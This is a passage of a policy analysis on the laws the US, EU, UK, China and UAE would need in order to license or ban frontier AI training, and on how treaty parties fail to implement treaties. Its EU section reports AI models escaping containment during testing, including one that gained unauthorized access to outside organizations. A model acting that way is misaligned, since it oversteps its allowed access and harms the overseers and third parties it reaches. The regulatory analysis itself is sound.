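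The secretary's authority to define advanced AI, which Wilkins describes as "total", is also open to challenge, because Congress may delegate decisions to an agency only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. This test is not demanding. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that lets an agency set the charges that fund telephone and internet subsidies, because Congress had said what the money was for and limited the amount to what was sufficient for that purpose. An AI statute could meet the test by requiring the secretary to keep the threshold at a level that covers dangerous abilities named in the statute.

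The statute should also explicitly give the agency the power to change the threshold. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. An agency that relied on a vague phrase to lower the threshold could therefore lose that power in the first lawsuit.

### Two-thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses

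The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, or 67 if all 100 are present. The Chemical Weapons Convention got 74 votes in 1997. Two years later the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty got only 48, and the Senate has never approved it.

A president can also make a congressional-executive agreement, which both houses approve by ordinary legislation. The United States has often used this route for trade agreements and has also used it for arms control. In 1972 the Senate approved the treaty limiting missile defenses by a two-thirds vote, while both houses approved the accompanying agreement on offensive missiles by joint resolution. A 1961 arms control law expressly allows either route for agreements that limit American armaments in a militarily significant way. Some scholars argue that the most important international commitments must go to the Senate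 as treaties, but courts have avoided deciding the question.

This second route suits an AI agreement well. Congress has to pass a criminal statute anyway, so one bill could approve the agreement, create the offenses and fund the regulator. It would also remove the risk that the Senate approves a treaty but the House refuses to pass the law implementing it. In practice the bill would still need about 60 votes in the Senate, not far below the two-thirds a treaty requires.

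Presidents can also make some agreements without Congress, which could include a joint declaration with China or a mutual promise to give notice before large training runs. Such an agreement would be quick to make, but it could not make training a crime, and the next president could drop it, as Trump did in 2018 with the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement.

Approval by the Senate or Congress does not guarantee that the United States will stay in an agreement. When senators challenged President Carter's decision to end a defense treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) without deciding whether he had needed their consent. Presidents have since withdrawn from several arms control treaties on their own. In 2023 Congress passed a law forbidding withdrawal from NATO without congressional approval. It could pass a similar law for an AI agreement, though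 nobody has tested such a law in court.

A president who withdrew from the treaty could not repeal the statute, however. American companies would still be under the ban, even though the United States would have lost its right to information about other countries' AI training. Congress should decide in advance whether it wants that. It could let the ban lapse some months after a withdrawal unless both houses voted to keep it. The delay would give the country time to rejoin and prevent a president from ending the ban overnight.

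### What the states add and preemption would remove

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois do not license training, but some of the information they produce would help enforce a training law. California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries may be the only official information about a powerful model before its release. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives oversight to the state's Department of Financial Services, an agency used to examining large companies. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. Fortune reports that in September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to speed up work on a law calling for independent oversight of AI companies.

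A state could try to go further and license training, but developers could move the work to a data center in another state. States also cannot make treaties. State laws are best understood as a source of information and a fallback while Congress does nothing.

Hashim reports that both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would preempt, or override, state laws aimed at frontier AI, including these three, but would leave child safety laws alone. Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thinks the draft would probably make it harder than it is today to get a court order against a dangerous model. Anthropic has said it will revise the preemption language.

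Proposals to preempt state AI laws often exempt "generally applicable" laws, such as ordinary rules on negligence or fraud. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025) found no cases that do much to clarify what the phrase would mean for AI, and says courts may take years to settle it. Until then, a state prosecutor could not be sure which laws still applied to a developer whose model had caused a disaster.

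The president cannot preempt these laws alone; only Congress, or a court applying federal law, can displace them. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation that directs the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. Bullock (2025) found the order nearly identical in substance to a leaked draft whose legal problems he had already analyzed.

Developers reasonably object to complying with dozens of different state rules, and a single federal training license would be better than 50 state ones. But this does not justify replacing California's quarterly summaries with a federal law that collects nothing similar. Congress could limit preemption to state duties whose subject is covered by a federal duty that the federal regulator has begun to enforce.

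## What the European Union, the United Kingdom and China would have to enact

If Congress banned a training run, a developer could still try to carry it out in France, Britain or China. The European Union (EU) supervises the companies that sell frontier models in Europe, Britain has no law on frontier AI, and China checks chatbots before the public can use them. All three would need new legislation to license or ban training.

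### The EU controls the market

Under the EU's AI Act, the authorities presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will pass it. It can argue that its model is an exception. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects companies to estimate their total training compute before the main training run starts, because they reserve chips long in advance. The Commission may therefore hear about a large run before it begins.

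The Commission can't refuse permission to train, though. If Larkfield, the invented company from the section on licenses, planned to sell its 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP model in Germany, it would notify the Commission and could start training the same day. It would also have to test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, more than the about $336 million it would cost to rent Larkfield's chips for ten weeks.

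None of these powers clearly lets the Commission stop a training run. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk, and it might argue that only a pause would do so. A developer that refused would risk a fine, but the Commission could not order the data center to switch off the chips.

Regulating the market covers a model trained in Virginia and sold in Berlin, which a European training license would not, but it largely misses a model that a company trains in Finland and never sells. The act's preamble exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes that are not essential to providing others with a product or service and do not affect people's rights. This exemption might cover a company that used a model only to automate its own AI research, one of the uses that supporters of a ban fear most.

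A developer can also keep training and stay out of Europe. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites GovAI research which found that companies delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, compared with the United States. European customers get these models late or not at all, but this does not slow the training.

### The dispute over research

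The Commission is now considering how far the AI Act applies inside a laboratory. Besides the escape from OpenAI into Hugging Face, an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing in the summer of 2026. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies volunteered documents, which the Commission's AI Office judged insufficient. The office then sent formal requests for information. In its first requests to leading developers, the Commission asked, among other things, whether they run models in environments the models can't break out of.

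On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies have a good defense, because Article 2(8) of the act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market, and both escapes happened during tests. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

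The text gives that view some support. Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use, and the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting with the main training run. But the guidelines don't bind a court, and Article 55 applies only to "providers", roughly companies that put a model on the market. The Commission's case would therefore be stronger if the developer later released the model that escaped.

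The research exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions" either, but the Commission would struggle to apply that exception to a model that accidentally broke into another company's servers. Although the model was operating outside the laboratory, the act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an accidental break-in.

The EU's Court of Justice would make the final ruling. If it sided with the companies, the act would have little effect on a model before release. A ruling for the Commission would require developers to manage risks during training, but they still would not need permission to train.

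### An EU license or ban

The simplest way to create a license would be to amend the AI Act so that the research exclusion no longer covered training runs above a threshold and developers needed the Commission's approval for those runs. The Commission would have to propose the amendment, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers vote, would have to pass it. The Council usually needs the votes of 55% of member states with 65% of the EU's population, so no single government could block the change.

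The EU already has a good procedure for updating a compute threshold. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure on its own, and the change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three.

A ban would be more open to challenge in court. The AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to keep national laws from obstructing the single market. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a directive against tobacco advertising because much of it did nothing to ease trade between member states. Four years later it upheld a ban on selling snus, a tobacco placed under the lip, partly because conflicting national bans would have disrupted trade. A training ban would probably survive on similar reasoning if several member states were already passing different laws against training. That reasoning would apply less clearly to a model that nobody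 intends to sell, because such a model is much further from the market than snus.

The EU can fine companies, but it can't send anyone to prison. It could pass a directive requiring member states to make unlicensed training a crime, and national parliaments would then write the offense. Denmark does not take part in such criminal laws, and Ireland can choose whether to. This leaves a gap, because Ireland hosts many of Europe's data centers.

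France might want to license training on its own, without waiting for the EU. The first paragraph of the AI Act's preamble describes the act as preventing member states from restricting the "development, marketing and use" of AI systems unless the act allows it. France could reply that a preamble is not binding and that the act itself does not regulate development before a system goes on the market. France might well be right, but a developer would almost certainly sue.

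The EU can legislate much faster than it did with the AI Act. In 2021 it passed the law on COVID travel certificates about three months after the Commission proposed it.

### Who can sign for Europe

The EU can join a treaty in its own right. When an agreement would affect rules the EU has already adopted, only the EU may conclude it. In September 2024 the EU signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI as a single party.

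A treaty on training would be different, partly because the AI Act does not regulate most training and partly because the Treaty on European Union makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". Only France, for example, can promise that the French army will not train a frontier model. If a treaty covered military training, as Scher and colleagues' draft does, it would almost certainly have to be a "mixed" agreement, which both the EU and its member states join.

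A government could not exempt a commercial developer from EU law so easily. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice held that EU law applied when governments made telecom companies keep customer data for security purposes. By the same logic, an EU licensing requirement for training could bind a private company even if its government called the work important for national security.

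For the EU's part of a mixed agreement, the Council would authorize negotiations and later, with the European Parliament's consent, conclude the treaty. Each member state would also ratify it under its own constitution, which can take years. In 2016 the regional parliament of Wallonia, in Belgium, delayed the signing of the EU's trade agreement with Canada. The EU and Canada have applied most of that agreement provisionally since September 2017, although several member states had still not ratified it years later. An AI treaty's rules for companies could also be applied provisionally, while its military rules would take effect only after the national parliaments approved them.

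The nuclear safeguards agreement of 1973 is a more encouraging precedent. Its parties were the International Atomic Energy Agency, Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community) and the seven Euratom member states without nuclear weapons. Euratom's inspectors were already checking nuclear material in those states. Under a similar AI treaty, the Commission's inspectors could do most of the routine work and the treaty body could check their work.

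Before the EU concludes a treaty, a member state or an EU institution can ask the Court of Justice whether the treaty is compatible with EU law. If the court finds that it isn't, the treaty can't enter into force unless either it or the EU's own treaties are amended. In 2014 the court stopped the EU from joining the European Convention on Human Rights on the terms its negotiators had agreed. It would probably object to Scher and colleagues' draft too, since the draft would let the United States and China change the EU's obligations without the EU's consent.

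Once in force, an EU agreement binds the EU's institutions and the member states, and courts can directly apply any clause that is clear and unconditional. A clause requiring governments to ban training would still need an EU regulation to implement it, and prison sentences would require offenses in national law.

### Britain: a promise but no statute

A company in Britain can train a model of any size without a license and without telling an AI regulator. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026, found ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. They include insufficient controls on training and containment, no mandatory incident reporting, and no power to restrict or halt deployment.

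The government's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is one of the world's leading centers for testing advanced models, but it isn't a regulator. It has no statutory powers over developers and depends on their cooperation. The committee points out that this doesn't guarantee access to models before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. If it became the licensing authority, it would gain the right to demand access, but companies might talk to it less openly.

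Britain's governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced a bill to do so. ControlAI has built a campaign around the promise, and by December 2025 more than 100 members of the two houses of Parliament had backed its statement, which warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. The statement mentions neither a license nor a ban, so their support for it doesn't show that they would vote for either. The British bill mentioned earlier goes further by proposing to ban superintelligence, but bills without government support rarely become law.

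In an October press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026), the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". But Breese (2026) reported the same month, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.

On December 5, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, called on developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before release. The next day, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a law requiring independent tests, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, so a British law would do little to restrain it and might leave Britain without the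 technology. The government prefers to seek common safeguards, including a proposed "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, when it leads the G20 in 2027.

Reynolds has a point about testing foreign models, because a developer that dislikes the tests can skip the British market. The argument is much weaker against a license for training inside Britain. Such a law would not cover a model trained in Texas, so its developer would have no new reason to keep it from British customers. For the same reason, the law would do little about today's frontier models. It would mainly let Britain join a treaty and stop companies from moving there to escape another country's ban.

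Britain has hardware worth licensing. Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. If each chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% of that, the machine could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in under two months.

### What British ministers could do now

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the most relevant legislation now before Parliament. The government tabled an AI amendment to it on October 19. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation and consultation with industry would follow.

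Smith, who criticizes the amendment, reads it much more broadly. On her account, if an energy company or data center used an AI model, the bill could cover the model's developer as a critical supplier, wherever the developer was based. The government could then inspect the developer, order tests and impose sanctions. Even on this reading, the powers would depend on who uses the model, so the bill would probably not cover a developer that trained a huge model in Britain but supplied it to nobody.

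The bill is not yet law. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24 and that the bill was due back in the Lords on December 7.

Members of the House of Lords have gone further by calling for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, as Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Ministers have explored a power to restrict access to systems that pose serious national security risks, according to Howse (2026) in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*. Restricting access would not stop a training run, because nobody outside the company has access to an unfinished model.

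In an extreme case, UK ministers might use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets them make emergency regulations, which can prohibit specified activities, if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or if war or terrorism threatens serious damage to security. They would have to show that the need was urgent and that existing law might not be enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days even if they do, though ministers can make new ones. Breaching the regulations can carry a prison sentence of at most three months. Ministers might be able to stop a training run this way after an AI system escaped in alarming circumstances, but the powers are too limited to support a licensing system.

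That would require an act of Parliament, and the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 is a fairly good guide to what it would look like. A government with a majority can legislate very quickly. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020, which has more than 100 sections, in less than a week. The licensing authority would take longer to build. The AI Security Institute receives about £80 million a year, while Metreweli put worldwide spending on AI at more than £2 trillion.

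British ministers negotiate and ratify treaties themselves. Before ratifying a treaty, they must normally lay it before Parliament for 21 sitting days under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010. The Commons can block ratification for as long as it keeps voting against it, but the Lords can't. Neither house has to vote in favor.

Ratification alone would not bind companies, because Britain is a dualist country. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Miller* (2017) that ministers can't use their treaty powers to change domestic law, so an AI treaty would need an act of Parliament. Britain usually passes the act first. The Chemical Weapons Act became law in April 1996, and Britain ratified the convention the following month.

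### China regulates public services

China's main rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures of 2023, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with six other agencies. A company must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. In practice, these requirements cover the major chatbots.

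The measures require developers to train on data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and get consent for personal information. During an inspection, developers must explain where their training data came from and how much they used. But Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A company could therefore train a very large model for its own use, or only for foreign customers, without filing anything under these rules.

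The assessment mostly concerns what a model writes. A 2024 technical standard that companies use to prepare for it calls for at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from subversion of state power to discrimination and infringement of trade secrets. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. A model capable of designing its own successor could pass all these tests.

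On paper, China's rules on research ethics are the nearest equivalent to prior approval of AI development in the EU, Britain or China. Under trial measures in force since December 2023, organizations doing ethically sensitive AI research must set up an ethics committee to approve each project before it starts. Outside experts must also review certain projects, including the development of models able to mobilize public opinion and of highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that put safety or health at risk. However, the rules are not a ready-made training license, because the developer appoints the committee that makes the first decision and there is no compute threshold.

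Chinese officials have discussed more serious dangers. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published with other bodies in 2025, covers the risk that humans lose control of AI. However, the framework is guidance. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commit the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure while strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision, but they do not create a procedure for approving training runs.

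China's government planned to submit a draft AI law to the legislature in both 2023 and 2024, but then dropped it from its annual plan. It appears to have preferred narrower rules since, and China seems to have no national statute on frontier AI as of December 2026. In 2023, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote a model law that would require a license to develop or provide any AI on a "negative list". If that list included training above 10^25 FLOP, the law would amount to a version of ControlAI's training license. The draft has no official status, but it shows that the idea of licensing AI development already exists in China.

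### What China would have to pass

The Cyberspace Administration couldn't create a training license alone. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, a ministry's rules may fill in the details of a license but not establish a new one. Establishing one generally takes a law from the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee, or a regulation from the State Council, China's cabinet. A State Council regulation would be faster because it doesn't need a vote in the legislature.

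In China, only the legislature can create a crime. When the scientist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that he had helped create the first gene-edited babies, no offense covered gene editing itself, so a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress then made it a crime to implant edited or cloned embryos, with a maximum sentence of seven years. The new offense took effect in March 2021, more than two years after the announcement, which is quick for a new crime but slow compared with the pace of AI development.

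A State Council regulation would also not cover the armed forces. The Central Military Commission makes the rules for China's armed forces, so it would have to issue a matching order if a treaty covered AI training by the military.

The Interim Measures let officials suspend a public service that breaks the rules, but not a private training run. The Chinese state has many informal ways to make a company stop training, which the next section discusses. A treaty partner would prefer a published rule, because foreign inspectors can't check whether an official has informally ordered a company to stop.

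The State Council negotiates treaties, and the Standing Committee decides whether to ratify the important ones, which under the 1990 law on treaty procedure include those that conflict with existing Chinese law. Lesser agreements need only the State Council's approval. The constitution doesn't settle whether courts may apply a treaty directly. Some Chinese statutes, such as the Maritime Code, give treaties priority in their own field. But a treaty obliging China to ban training would still need a Chinese law to define the offense.

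Hong Kong would need its own law because it has a separate legal system. The central government decides whether a treaty applies there after consulting Hong Kong's government. China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but Hong Kong did not pass its main ordinance to implement it until 2003. If an AI treaty followed the same course, a developer could train in Hong Kong for six years without committing a crime under the new rules.

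### A smaller host: the United Arab Emirates

A treaty also has to cover countries that develop few frontier models but host the chips. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is building a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, and the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. At two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 200 megawatts would power the 100,000 chips that Larkfield needs.

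The UAE appears to have no training license, but its rulers could create one quickly by federal decree. The Supreme Council, made up of the rulers of the seven emirates, ratifies treaties, and the constitution then obliges each emirate to pass any local rules a treaty requires. For now, American law may be a stronger restraint than any UAE law, because the campus depends on chips that need a US export license.

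The table compares the four as of December 2026.

| | What the law requires of frontier training | Power to stop a run | New law needed | How a treaty becomes binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Notification above 10^25 FLOP and risk duties for models sold in the EU; research exemption disputed | None clearly; the Commission can restrict sales and impose fines | EU regulation for a license or ban; national laws for prison sentences | Council and European Parliament approve; member states also ratify if the treaty covers national security |
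| United Kingdom | No license or notification | Only temporary emergency regulations | Act of Parliament | Ministers ratify unless the Commons objects; an act gives it domestic force |
| China | Data rules for public services; ethics review of some research | No express power over private runs; ethics bodies can withhold approval | State Council regulation or national law for a license; national law for a crime; separate rules for the army and Hong Kong | Standing Committee ratifies important treaties; a ban needs domestic law |
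| United Arab Emirates | No license apparent | None specific to training | Federal law or decree, with local rules | Supreme Council ratifies; emirates must implement |

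## Countries that ratify a treaty but do not carry it out

A government that has ratified an AI treaty may pass no law to carry it out, pass a law with important parts missing, or pass a complete law and not enforce it. There are good figures on missing and incomplete laws under older treaties. Unenforced laws are much harder to count, and they are probably the bigger danger in the few countries that can train frontier models.

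### Missing and incomplete laws

The Chemical Weapons Convention has some of the best records of whether countries pass the laws a treaty requires. Its treaty body, the OPCW, tracks whether each party has a basic set of laws that even a country without a chemical industry needs, including a ban, penalties, controls on the listed chemicals, and rules for citizens abroad. According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 130 of the 193 parties had the complete set on July 31, 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect. Another 36 had part of it, and 27 had no law or had not reported one.

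In 2013, 107 parties had complete laws, so the number has grown by about two a year. At that rate, the remaining 63 would need more than 30 years to complete theirs.

These figures depend heavily on what governments report about themselves. The OPCW sends parties a questionnaire every year, and 136 answered in 2025, including only nine of the 27 without a reported law. If a party doesn't answer, the OPCW usually keeps its previous status. The OPCW's staff compare answers with earlier ones and review some legal texts, but several governments told the staff they had no full overview of their own laws on the subject.

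Parties are better at banning chemical weapons than at the more practical parts of the law:

| Measure in national law | Parties reporting it in full | Counterpart in an AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on chemical weapons | 153 | Ban on the largest training runs |
| Penalties for breaking the ban | 150 | Prison or fines for banned training |
| Application to citizens abroad | 132 | Liability for staff who train a model in another country |
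| Protection of confidential information | 127 | Protection of code and weights |
| Access for inspectors | 118 | Access to data centers |
| Licensing of plants that make the most tightly controlled chemicals | 114 | Training licenses |
| Changes to the chemical list agreed in 2019 | 82 | A lower compute threshold |

Part of the decline is harmless, because only countries with certain chemical facilities need the rules on confidentiality, inspectors and licensing. The last row is more worrying, because five years after those changes became binding, 99 parties had either not acted on them or not told the OPCW what they had done. If an AI treaty divided its compute threshold by three every year, a country five years behind would permit training runs 243 times larger than the treaty allowed.

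Some countries avoid this delay because their chemical weapons laws refer to the convention's list instead of copying it. An AI statute could refer to "the threshold in force under the treaty", at least in countries whose constitutions let an international body change the definition of a crime.

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) took effect in 1975 and now covers more than 40,900 species, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species* (2026). The CITES secretariat reads and grades each party's laws itself. The laws must name the responsible authorities, prohibit trade that breaks the convention, penalize that trade, and allow officials to confiscate illegal specimens. Category 1 laws generally meet all four requirements, Category 2 laws meet one to three, and Category 3 laws meet none.

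CITES's *National laws for the implementation of the Convention* (2025) records that in December 2024, 117 of the 185 parties were in Category 1, 47 were in Category 2 and 20 were in Category 3. The secretariat had not yet graded the newest party. The share with complete laws was 63%, close to the 67% for chemical weapons, although the CITES secretariat grades the laws itself and the chemical weapons treaty body relies mostly on questionnaires. Long membership does not guarantee complete laws. Ecuador has been a party since the convention took effect, but its law was still in Category 2 in the country table from CITES (2025).

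Since 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has required every UN member, without the need for ratification, to adopt and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. More than 180 countries have submitted at least one report on their laws. A Security Council committee uses these reports and public sources to fill in a chart for each country, but it does not intend the charts to measure compliance. The high reporting rate therefore does not show how many countries have adequate laws. An AI treaty body should have the power to grade national laws, as the CITES secretariat does.

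The EU's AI Act was easier to carry out than a treaty that depends on national laws, since an EU regulation binds companies without any national statute. Member states still had until August 2, 2025, a year after the act entered into force, to name the national authorities that would enforce much of it. Denmark passed the necessary law in May 2025, but many of the 27 members missed the deadline. Italy's law took effect in October 2025, and the German cabinet did not approve a bill until February 2026. Frontier models still had a regulator because the Commission supervises them itself. But the act's bans on practices such as social scoring already applied, and some countries had no designated authority to enforce them.

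Most of these delays have ordinary causes. The OPCW lists other priorities, elections that replace the officials who understood the treaty, disagreement between ministries, staff turnover, and a lack of people who can draft the law. Of the 27 parties without a reported law, 25 have told the OPCW that they are working on a draft, though some drafts have been stuck for years. All but one of the 193 parties have named a National Authority, which is usually much easier than passing a law. An AI treaty should therefore give a country no credit for a new agency or a draft law until the statute is in force.

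### Complete laws that are not enforced

Laos completed its CITES law in 2024 and moved up to Category 1. On March 13, 2025, a recommendation to suspend trade in animals from Laos took effect because of problems with compliance and enforcement. Japan's trade ministry, METI, lists this suspension along with those for Nigeria, for a type of rosewood, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for pangolins, although both of those countries also have Category 1 laws. The categories grade the text of a law and don't measure whether customs officers inspect shipments.

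Large parties with Category 1 laws, such as China and the EU, have compliance problems too. In 2023 the CITES secretariat reported on China's commercial trade in live Asian elephants and on how the EU applied the rules for animals bred in captivity (Geneva Environment Network, 2023).

The Volkswagen scandal is a more serious European example. The company sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. German regulators had approved many of these cars for the whole EU, but American researchers and regulators exposed the cheating. In December 2016 the European Commission opened proceedings against seven countries. The Czech Republic, Greece and Lithuania had not put the required penalties into their laws, while Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and Britain had penalties but had not applied them to Volkswagen.

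Germany had an obvious reason to be lenient with Volkswagen, one of its largest employers. The state of Lower Saxony also holds 20% of the company's voting rights. A government that sees an AI company as a national champion would have similar reasons to overlook an unlicensed training run. Foreigners would also find the run harder to test than a car, which they can buy.

### How enforcement could fail in China

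"A Narrow Path" would give national regulators a good deal of independence from politicians, along with the power to stop training runs, revoke licenses and dissolve companies. Such independence is a poor fit for China, where regulators answer to the government and the Communist Party. China set up a separate electricity regulator in 2003, but the state planning agency kept control of prices, and in 2013 the government merged the regulator into its energy administration.

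Chinese regulators can still act forcefully when the leadership wants them to. In November 2020 they stopped the stock market listing of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. Its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticized financial regulation the month before. Officials can also summon executives for a warning, work through Party committees inside companies, or have an app removed from app stores, as they did with the ride-hailing company Didi in 2021. They could probably stop a training run within a day without citing any AI statute.

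The same dependence on political leaders could work against a treaty. If leaders decided that a company's next model was strategically important, the regulator might accept a low estimate of the compute used, and later a badly run safety test. Each concession would look minor, and officials would have little incentive to report them abroad. China's AI regulators already tend to enforce their rules in campaigns that follow political priorities, which is a weak basis for licensing because licenses need continuous enforcement.

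Local governments are another place where enforcement is likely to fail. Chinese officials advance partly by delivering growth and investment, so a successful AI company is valuable to them. Anhui province backs the speech-recognition company iFlytek, for example, and Guizhou has built much of its development strategy around data centers. An official in such a province might delay an inspection or warn the company that one was coming. Cloud providers and chip suppliers have local protectors too, so even a strictly supervised developer might find a data center operator who did not ask for its license.

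China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017 shows how a government's commitments can go unenforced and what can be done about it. Local governments in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions, disabling monitors and postponing enforcement. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton into air monitors to lower the readings, and a court later sent several of them to prison.

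In 2016 China's central government began sending its own inspection teams, independent of local officials, and by the end of 2017 they had covered every province. By the official count, authorities punished about 18,000 people after the first round. Fine-particle pollution in the region around Beijing fell by roughly 40% between 2013 and 2017. The inspections contributed by making it much riskier for local officials to cheat, but the government also closed or converted many coal boilers.

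Central inspectors are useful only if the central government wants the law enforced. They would stop a province from protecting a developer against Beijing's wishes. If Beijing were protecting the developer, only foreign inspectors or foreign intelligence services could expose this.

China's regulation of civilian nuclear power is a better model than an independent regulator. The National Nuclear Safety Administration is part of the environment ministry and far from independent in the Western sense, but it has technical expertise and a good record, and it has invited foreign experts to review its work. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the government held back this strategic industry for the sake of safety, approving no new plants for more than a year and a half.

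The nuclear comparison has two weaknesses. A few state-owned companies build and run China's reactors, whereas private companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot train many of its best AI models. China also chooses which of its civilian nuclear facilities the IAEA may inspect, because it is a recognized nuclear-weapon state. An AI treaty could not let a government choose which data centers inspectors see. The nuclear model is still useful for its emphasis on competence and outside review, which a treaty can test directly, whereas nobody could verify a Chinese promise of independence from the Party.

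### Model laws and legal help

CITES, like the OPCW, offers its parties a model law and feedback on their drafts. Between November 2023 and the end of 2024, its secretariat gave 43 parties written analyses or other advice on their laws, and the laws of five parties moved up to Category 1. CITES attributes this progress to the parties' own efforts, its legal help and money from donors.

Such help is cheap. The secretariat's entire budget for 2026, which also covers its other work, is about $6.6 million, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 November* (2025). A developer would pay about twice that budget to rent chips for a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

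Legal advice does little when a government has no interest in passing the law. In 2018, CITES listed 20 parties whose poor legislation needed priority attention, and by February 2025 only six of them had reached Category 1: Botswana, India, Laos, Mauritania, Pakistan and Tanzania. Most of the others had received repeated comments on their drafts. An AI treaty body would therefore also need ways to put pressure on governments.

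### Cutting off trade

The CITES standing committee can recommend that all parties suspend commercial trade in listed species with a country that lacks adequate laws. The threat sometimes works. In November 2023 the committee recommended suspending trade with several countries unless they acted within 60 days. One of them, Sierra Leone, has since completed its law and entered Category 1.

Oman took longer. In 2020 it reported that its draft law was waiting for approval, and in July 2023 it reported the same thing. The suspension took effect in January 2024, and Oman adopted the law that October, after more help from the secretariat than any other party had received. But the law needed regulations to be complete, and Oman was still on METI's list in November 2025. The suspension probably sped up the law's adoption, since Oman had made little visible progress before 2024.

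Other governments have learned to avoid suspension without passing a law. A country can avoid it by taking "significant and substantive steps" within the 60 days, and a new draft with a timetable may be enough. Mongolia avoided suspension twice by sending updates, and the secretariat concluded that this seemed to be the only purpose of its reports. Comoros sent a draft in January 2024 and then stopped communicating, but its suspension did not take effect until May 2025.

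Some countries live with the penalty. Djibouti and Somalia have been suspended from legal wildlife trade since 2004 and still have no adequate law. War and weak government explain much of this in Somalia, but the loss of trade has not been enough to get either country to pass one.

CITES rules also leave room for political discretion. A decision from before 2016 stated that the committee "shall" recommend suspensions for parties that had failed to legislate, except in exceptional circumstances. Under the current decision, compliance measures "may" include a suspension. An AI treaty would do better to make the penalty automatic and lift it only when inspectors confirm that the law is in force. Its committee would then have to agree to exempt a country instead of agreeing to penalize it.

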